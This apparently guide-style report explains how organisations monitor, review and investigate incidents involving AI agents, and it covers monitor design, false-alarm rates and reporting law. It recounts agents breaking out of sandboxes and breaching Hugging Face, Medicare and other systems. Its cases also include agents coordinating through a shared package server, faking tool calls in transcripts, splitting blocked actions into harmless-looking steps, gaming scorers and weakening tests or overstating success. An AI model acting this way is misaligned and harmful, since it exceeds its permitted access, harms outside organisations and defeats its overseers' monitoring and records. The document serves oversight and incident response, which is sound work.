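Live monitoring checks a session while it runs, early enough to stop an action. Review after the session ends can only help people limit the damage and prevent a repeat.

On Anthropic's platform, a monitoring program can follow events as they arrive. But if a tool's policy is `always_allow`, the command may already be running when the program receives the tool call, and an interrupt may come too late. The customer could instead set the tool to `always_ask` and let the monitor answer the approval requests, passing doubtful ones to the person on call. If the monitor crashes, the session will wait indefinitely, so the customer also needs an alert for that.

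A live monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. An agent that compresses the `config` folder might be making a backup or preparing to steal it, and the next few commands would show which. A later reviewer can read those commands, check the package registry and compare the session with other nights. A false alarm from a live monitor can also do more harm. At midnight, it can leave the build broken until morning, while a false alarm in later review wastes a few minutes.

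AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, needed both monitoring and review during an incident in its own testing. Staff began reviewing an agent's activity within minutes of an alert and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agent had already opened a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) on a real public project. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, to check for similar incidents.

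### What providers monitor

Providers run some monitoring, mostly to catch customers who misuse their models. Anthropic relies on its safety classifiers and on the 30-day retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a model released in March 2026, lists a "conversation monitor" and "actor level enforcement" among its cybersecurity safeguards. "Actor level enforcement" presumably means acting against an account instead of a single conversation.

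Legitimate customers can trigger these systems. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (AISI, 2025) examined 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent triggered its provider's policy detector in 30 percent of its attempts, although AISI ran the exercises as safety tests.

A build agent that publishes an unwanted package breaks the customer's rules but probably not the provider's, so a misuse classifier is unlikely to flag it. Anthropic's `auto` permission policy is the closest thing to a check against the customer's wishes, because it takes into account what the customer has requested before letting a tool call run. Anthropic's description of the session viewer doesn't mention safety flags, so a customer may not learn from the viewer that Anthropic has flagged a session.

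OpenAI has described closer monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (the sequences of steps agents took) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level. The monitor also flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what people notice, but comparing its alerts with employee reports can't reveal misconduct that both missed. OpenAI built the monitor for internal use, so it may not cover Agents API customers' sessions.

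### Monitoring a sequence of actions

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a problem that develops over several hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company encountered this with a long-running model it used internally.

In one experiment, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request publicly. In another case, a security control blocked the model, which then took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around the control.

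OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained this model to do better.

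To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It reported no catch rate or false-alarm rate. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so the comparison is imprecise.

One of the misses shows why a customer might grade severity differently. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. The actual harm was small, but a customer deciding what to let an agent do would want to know what the command could have done.

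Customers can build a simpler version of this monitor. At intervals, a program sends a second model the agent's task, its restrictions and all its actions so far, and prompts it to identify the result those actions are leading to. The program can take the restrictions from the event history, so the monitor still has the order not to publish even if compaction has removed it from the agent's context window. The main drawback is repeated reading. If a session has 400 tool calls and the monitor rereads everything after every 20, it reads about ten times as much text as a single check at the end.

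### Start with rules for known dangers

Later review should also begin with the check that takes the least computing, a set of fixed rules that a program applies to every session. The software firm could list any session in which the agent published a package, changed a test file, contacted a new host or had a tool call refused. A rule produces the same result every time, and an engineer can see why it selected a session.

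Rules work badly when the same behaviour can take many forms. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe searching transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused a task. The search found a few, but models phrased their refusals in many ways, and some refusals contained none of the words.

In the invented trace, a rule that searched tool results for "Published" would have found the unwanted package, but one that searched for tool calls named "publish" would have missed it because the agent ran a pipeline named "verify". The firm should therefore write rules that check the effects of tool calls as well as the calls themselves, using the registry's log where it can.

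### Let a model read the transcripts

A language model can look for behaviour that is hard to express as a rule. The customer writes a rubric that defines the behaviour and gives examples, and the model applies it to each transcript.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built such a system to find agents that cheated on its tests, and describes it in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models review each transcript using a rubric that lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for unanticipated kinds. Each model gives its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5.

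The message numbers are worth copying because, as Dubois and colleagues warn, these reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of judging it. The prompt should clearly mark where the transcript begins and ends, and the customer should retest the whole setup after changing the reviewing model.

Published error rates depend heavily on what the model is meant to detect. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal detector that correctly labelled 99 percent of 400 transcripts. A single researcher supplied the labels used to check it, because refusals are relatively easy for a person to recognise.

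*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers less obvious behaviour, such as whether an agent followed its instructions. On each of three benchmarks, people checked 31 to 49 runs that a model had flagged, and they agreed with 87 to 100 percent of the flags. The researchers didn't measure how many cases the model missed, because people would have had to read many long transcripts it hadn't flagged.

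*MALT* (METR, 2025) measured how often monitors miss bad behavior. METR assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Some agents had cheated, and others had deliberately performed badly. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs. Access to the agent's written reasoning, which customers often don't have, greatly helped monitors detect deliberate underperformance but made little difference for cheating, which usually shows in the code.

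Most of METR's examples of underperformance came from models that METR had told to underperform, and many were obvious. A monitor might do worse on an agent that misbehaved unprompted and more subtly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that detection accuracy depends on how strong the monitoring model is relative to the agent. A customer that upgrades its agent should therefore retest its existing monitor.

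The best evidence from ordinary work comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in summer 2026 by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to check 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or that weakened tests or reviews without permission. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe finding and could overturn it. Severe overstatement appeared in 1.8 percent of sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9 percent.

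These rates don't transfer directly to another company. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's instructions contained many review rules that the agent could break. Transluce also designed the process mainly to avoid false accusations, so it may have missed cases. Omissions were especially hard to find because the judge had to search the entire transcript to confirm that the agent had never done something.

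In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defend using one fallible model to check another because looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for a well-defined behaviour, and the results for refusals support it. It is less convincing for omissions, because the judging model has no single passage to find.

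### What an outcome grader can show

An outcome grader checks the result of a session instead of the steps that led to it. For the build agent, it might run the tests on the repaired branch. A pass shows that those tests succeeded at that moment. The session would pass whether the agent repaired the bug, deleted a failing test or published a package along the way.

A failing score can also hide differences between runs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch.

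They also examined tests in which agents act as airline customer-service staff. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the tasks about equally reliably. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pushed for exceptions to company policy, a difference that a company choosing between them on task success alone would have missed.

Graders also make mistakes about results. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. After they removed those tasks, the average score, meaning the share of tasks an agent would complete five times out of five, rose from 20.8 to 40 percent. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar check of a model that graded answers to data-analysis questions. Human annotators regraded 450 answers without seeing the model's verdicts and disagreed with 31 of them. In 22 of those cases, the model had passed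 a wrong answer. Half of the 450 verdicts were passes, so about one pass in ten was wrong.

The firm can make its grader more useful by also checking for side effects. It could compare the test files' hashes from before and after the session and look for new packages in the registry. This would catch some misconduct that leaves a lasting trace, but it wouldn't catch an agent reading a file it shouldn't have. Sessions that Anthropic's grader marks `satisfied` should therefore stay in the pool for review.

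### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one in 1,000 of the larger company's 100,000 sessions is harmful, and its monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful sessions and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged sessions are harmful, or about one in twelve. The monitor rarely misjudges a session, but there are so many harmless sessions that the 1 percent it flags by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones.

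The flagged sessions are still worth reading. At fifteen minutes each, reviewers would need about 272 hours, and they would find 90 harmful sessions if they recognised every one. If they read randomly chosen sessions for the same number of hours, they would expect to find about one.

At the 5 percent false-alarm rate in METR's test, the company would get roughly 5,080 flags, and about one in sixty would be real. METR concluded that its monitors could be useful to someone with the capacity to review false alarms, but need significant improvement for people who can tolerate only very few.

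A second model that checks each flag can reduce the work. If it removed 80 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the real flags, the company would have about 285 flags left, about 86 of them real. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because two models can make the same mistakes.

The result also depends on how common the harm is. If 2 percent of sessions were harmful, close to Transluce's rate for each kind of severe misconduct, the original monitor would raise 2,780 flags and about 65 percent of them would be real. The company should therefore estimate its own rate of harmful sessions before deciding that a monitor raises too many false alarms.

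How sensitive the monitor should be depends on its purpose. For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend minimising misses, because people can easily dismiss the false alarms. A company that wants to know whether misconduct is rising from month to month has to control both misses and false alarms.

### Choose sessions by risk and at random

Some sessions are worth having a person review even if nothing flagged them. The company can select sessions in which the agent could change a production system, used a new version of its configuration, or wrote to a memory store that other agents read. Anthropic's session list shows each session's status, token use and cost, which helps reviewers find unusual ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously quickly. If a repair that usually takes an hour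 finished in two minutes, the agent might have deleted the failing test.

Reviewers should also group related sessions. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) argues that a judge that reads one transcript at a time misses failures visible only across several. If every repair in November skipped the same payment test, each decision might look reasonable by itself, but the repetition would lead a reviewer to the note from October.

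Risk-based selection finds only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to look for, so the company also needs a random sample. If a fraction p of sessions is harmful and a reviewer reads n sessions at random from a very large pool, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 300 sessions has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of finding at least one harmful one. She would have to read 2,995 to raise that chance to 95 percent. These figures assume that she recognises harm whenever she reads it.

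If the company reads 300 random sessions and finds no harmful ones, it can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of all its sessions are harmful, which could still mean nearly 1,000 harmful sessions a year.

A random sample is also a poor way to find out what the monitor misses. Ten harmful sessions remain among the 98,911 that the monitor didn't flag, and a sample of 300 would have about a 3 percent chance of including one. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest testing with artificial examples. The company could run an agent with harmless imitations of its tools, instruct it to break a rule, and check whether the monitor flags the session. As with METR's prompted examples, these sessions may be easier to detect than real cases.

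### What people have to decide

When a monitor flags a session, a person still has to decide whether the agent did something wrong. The reviewer needs the agent's instructions, the events around the flagged action and, often, information from outside the transcript. Transluce couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. Some users kept working after the agent bypassed a review, which might mean they approved or hadn't noticed.

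People can disagree about the same transcript. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 120 agent episodes. They had to recalibrate and rejudge one question, whether the agent had complied with policy, before settling their remaining differences in a joint session. Both worked for the same software vendor, so people from different companies might have disagreed more. The larger company should write down what counts as a violation and have two people separately judge a share of the sessions.

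The reviewers of that share shouldn't see the monitor's verdict before reaching their own, because it could influence them. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Long queues of false alarms may also make reviewers careless, much as Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many approval prompts. The company can check for this by adding a few known harmful sessions to each reviewer's queue. If reviewers start to miss them, it should shorten the queue or raise the monitor's threshold, though with a higher threshold the monitor will miss more harmful sessions.

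### Use the findings to change permissions

Reviewing a session makes later ones safer only if someone changes what the agent can do. If a reviewer finds that the build agent published a package, the firm can remove that permission from the agent's credentials and add a rule that flags any future publication. It should also move scheduled deployments to the corrected version of the agent. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed in its long-running model into new tests, which it used before restoring access.

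Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable. The evidence needed depends on what the agent could damage. Three hundred clean sessions may be enough to let the build agent install libraries without approval in a disposable sandbox, because the firm can easily undo a mistake there. They are weak evidence for letting it delete production data, since they don't rule out a rate of one harmful session in 200.

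After confirming a new kind of problem, the firm should also search its older sessions for it. If the firm follows the suggested retention schedule, it has to finish routine reviews within 30 days, while it still has the full text of every session.

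## Investigating and reporting an incident

Suppose the software firm's morning review finds that the build agent published date-utils 2.3.2 overnight against its instructions. The agent may still be working, other companies' builds may be downloading the package, and the firm's cleanup program may be about to delete the records needed to work out what happened.

### The order of the work

The firm should stop the agent first. An interrupt doesn't end background workflow runs, so the firm has to check every thread and workflow in the session. It also has to pause any scheduled deployment that would start the agent again, and check other sessions that share the agent's memory store or git token.

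Next, the firm should revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, including any key the agent could have read in a file. An agent that is still running may respond to a credential that stops working by looking for another, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face described below. If nobody can stop the agent within minutes, the firm should revoke the credentials anyway.

The firm should put the session on legal hold before deleting or rebuilding anything. The hold exempts the session from the cleanup program and saves complete copies of its records. If the sandbox is self-hosted, the firm should also copy the disk before wiping the machine. It should ask the provider in writing to keep anything that only the provider holds, such as proxy logs and safety flags.

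An engineer can then reconstruct the session from its event history and ask affected outsiders for their logs. The package registry may have a record of how many times others downloaded the package, and a client can check whether its own builds used it. Outsiders can search their logs faster if the firm gives them exact times, account names and the package's hash.

The firm should notify outsiders before it finishes the reconstruction. A short message with the known facts, the open questions and a person to call would let a client block the package the same day. Permanent corrections should wait until the reconstruction is done, because a fix based on incomplete facts may close only one of several routes.

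Three incidents from 2026 tested this order. All three involved the laboratories' own agents during tests or training, and none took place in a customer's hosted session.

| Incident | Unauthorised access | When the laboratory found it | When it told those affected | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
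| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | A review of old transcripts |
| An OpenAI agent at a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | A review of training incidents |

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

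OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared server that OpenAI had provided for agents to install software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

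The server failed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement that blocked the known weaknesses. But the leaders of the incident response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The agents later got into Hugging Face's production systems, using exposed credentials and flaws they had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

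OpenAI followed much of the recommended order on 5 July, including preserving the storage before rebuilding. The weak steps were reconstruction and correction. The responders fixed the server but not the agents' habit of using it to communicate.

### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

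On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Both companies had kept enough evidence to recognise the match as soon as they compared it.

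OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that all work involving that family of research models had stopped. On 29 July they found another version of the model still running. A customer could make the same mistake by correcting its agent but forgetting a scheduled deployment that uses an older version.

On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. After an incident, a customer should therefore search memory stores, shared folders and package caches for anything the agent left behind.

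OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. A customer can give its on-call engineer the same instruction, provided it accepts that some false alarms will interrupt useful work.

### Counting the agents

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. METR and Redwood each host a copy of the same report.

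The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the part of the package server that agents had used as their main message board. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full written reasoning.

To find the participants, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts containing both, which is apparently where the figure of about 1,200 agents comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then read all the transcripts for signs of an attack on Hugging Face and identified roughly 700 participants. Preparatory work, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, counted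 as participation, so some of the 700 may never have entered Hugging Face's systems.

The investigators also checked for missing transcripts by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. With one miss in a sample of 100, the true figure could be as low as about 95 percent, which would still be good coverage.

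During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully faked some tool calls until they received the larger set. An outside investigator should therefore ask the customer or provider for all session records that match a stated rule, then check the collection against a record from another source.

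The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a web server. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours off. Hosted event histories usually have timestamps, which spares a customer this work.

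### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI was running a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

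This explanation is more convincing than the early one because it accounts for why agents that already had their flags kept going. It also affects the fix, because moving the answers out of reach would have done little to deter agents that were trying to understand the scorer.

A customer investigating its own agent would find it much harder to establish the agent's motive. The conclusion about Hugging Face depended on full written reasoning, which customers of hosted platforms generally don't receive.

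### What the investigators could not settle

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that something external had ended the runs but couldn't establish what, so they don't know how far the attack would have gone.

They also couldn't rule out false entries in the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked tool calls. In some of these, the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the examples they found were small tests, but a skilful fake would be harder to spot. In a report published the same day, OpenAI said that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means different logs or a narrower kind of manipulation.

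The investigators also could not rule out edits to the message board, because agents had regained administrator access to the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. They considered edits unlikely because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to edit the board.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers used about $400,000 in free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This created another uncertainty, because the model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for a chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models under investigation. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

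The investigators couldn't question the model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was sensible containment, but it meant they couldn't test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. A provider may also retire or update a model before a customer finishes investigating, so the customer should do any harmless reruns early.

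### What carries over from the Hugging Face case

A customer's build agent doesn't normally work on hacking exercises, and it runs with safeguards that these agents lacked. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its production harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and neither result comes from a field test.

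OpenAI had isolated each agent, but they all used the same package server, which became a channel between them. The same danger applies to a company's build agents, which may share a package cache, a memory store or a code repository. After an incident in one session, the investigator should list the services that session shared with others and search every session that used them at the time.

The faked tool calls also matter to customers, because an agent that has taken control of its sandbox could put false results into a hosted event history. This is another reason to check the registry's upload log for date-utils 2.3.2.

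### Three breaches in old transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic decided to search its own past cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. It had no alert to start from. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The review began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it saw suspicious transcripts, and identified the three incidents on Friday.

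Six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

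The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have found the open connection sooner by testing every route to the internet, monitoring runs live, or reviewing the network logs and transcripts more thoroughly.

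Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. The open connection and the false instruction support this view. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it less well, because the model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and never stopped for that reason. When Anthropic published this account, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

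These models, too, were running without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic had told them to break into something. A customer's agent would rarely have such an instruction. But customers and providers also divide responsibility for the network, and the customer may be wrong about what its agent can reach. In Pluto Security's test of Anthropic's hosted sandbox, for example, the list of reachable hosts included six that the tester hadn't allowed.

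Customers can easily copy this method of discovery by searching their own stored sessions when another company reports a new kind of incident. For example, a customer that had saved network destinations for a year could look for any session that contacted a host outside the approved list. Anthropic could find the April runs only because it still had their transcripts in July.

### The Medicare portal

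Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that, in the Medicare case, OpenAI's model was looking for public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria. It was running in an internal training and evaluation environment. When it had trouble getting the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records or individual patients' data.

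OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later that month.

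OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had concluded that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach without the email.

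In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon gives a separate reason for the choice of address, explaining that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training runs live and notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

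By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on about 7,000 dedicated processors. In the summer, Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm advising companies that deploy agents, had cautioned that two laboratory disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. The later count makes it less plausible that the incidents were isolated accidents, at least for OpenAI.

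This case is the most relevant to customers' sessions, because many customers give agents similar research tasks. A firm could ask an agent for market statistics, and the agent could try to get around a block on a page. The customer should instruct the agent to stop and report when a site refuses access, and should set network rules that block sites the task doesn't need. A reviewer can search for repeated refusals followed by a request to the same host that unexpectedly succeeds.

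The firm should also decide in advance whom it would notify. A contact list for its clients, its provider and the main services its agents use takes an afternoon to prepare. For an organisation not on the list, a published security contact is a reasonable start, but someone should follow up by phone until a person confirms receipt.

### What an investigator needs

In a 2025 paper, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed dividing the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as how a developer trained the model; contextual factors, such as planted instructions; and cognitive factors, such as the agent misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

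In the date-utils case, the publishing step hidden in the pipeline file was part of the context, and the subagent's conclusion that the pipeline only ran tests was a cognitive error. The firm could establish both facts from the event history and the file. It couldn't find out whether training had made the model too trusting of another agent's report, because the provider holds that information.

The Hugging Face investigation supports the proposal's emphasis on activity logs and tools. The contents of the package server were as important as the transcripts, and transcripts alone would have been much harder to check for gaps. But the investigation also required things that a list of records doesn't cover, including a way to verify that the records were complete, staff who could explain how the company had assembled them, and enough computing power to read them.

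METR had published its own proposal in July. According to The Decoder, METR said an investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse. It should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's corrections would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

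The August investigation was limited to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned corrections would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

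The researchers also wanted to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They took no payment apart from the free credits and stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on an invitation has less freedom than one with a legal right to enter. An advantage of the voluntary arrangement was speed, as the researchers were reading transcripts nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

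A customer can arrange a smaller version of this in its contract. The provider would agree to preserve a session's records on request, answer an investigator's questions about how it produced them, and confirm which model, harness and safeguards were active during the session.

### Who must tell whom

An incident like the unwanted package probably involves no personal data, so the duties of customer and provider come mainly from their contract. The customer should check whether the provider must report a security problem or a flagged session, how quickly, and to which address. It should also settle who contacts outsiders. Because the customer chose the task, the tools and the credentials, it should plan to contact them itself unless the platform is clearly at fault.

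Laws add duties for particular systems, companies and kinds of data.

| Rule | Who tells whom | About what | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the national authority where the incident occurred | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In effect from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
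| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor tells the controller; controller tells the data protection authority | Personal data breaches | Without undue delay; 72 hours for the controller, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
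| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer tells the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| California's data-breach law | Business tells affected residents | Listed kinds of personal data | 30 days | Deadline since 1 January 2026 |

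Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the delayed high-risk rules apply. After that, a recruitment agency whose agent unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity would clearly have to report the incident if the agency counted as the system's provider under the Act. An organisation that uses someone else's high-risk system must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

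Under Article 73, a provider may also send an incomplete first report, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to correct its recruitment agent overnight should therefore preserve the old version and notify the authority first.

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. For a hosted agent, the customer is usually the controller and the platform's provider is usually the processor. The controller must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell the people concerned if the risk is high. The contract between the controller and the processor has to require the processor to help with these duties.

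The critical safety incidents covered by California's SB 53 mostly involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody would often fall outside the law. SB 53 also applies to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to a software firm that uses one. Every US state has a data-breach law, but these laws typically cover personal information such as Social Security numbers and wouldn't cover the theft of source code alone.

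Australia's data-breach scheme covers personal information whose exposure is likely to cause serious harm. The Medicare statistics were non-public but apparently contained no such information, so the scheme may not have applied. At the hearing, Kwon described OpenAI's notices as "voluntary actions" and supported mandatory reporting, which the government was considering.

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee that they are reported quickly. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that Services Australia had reported under the existing scheme. In 117 cases (71 percent), the agency reported the breach at least 50 days after becoming aware of it.

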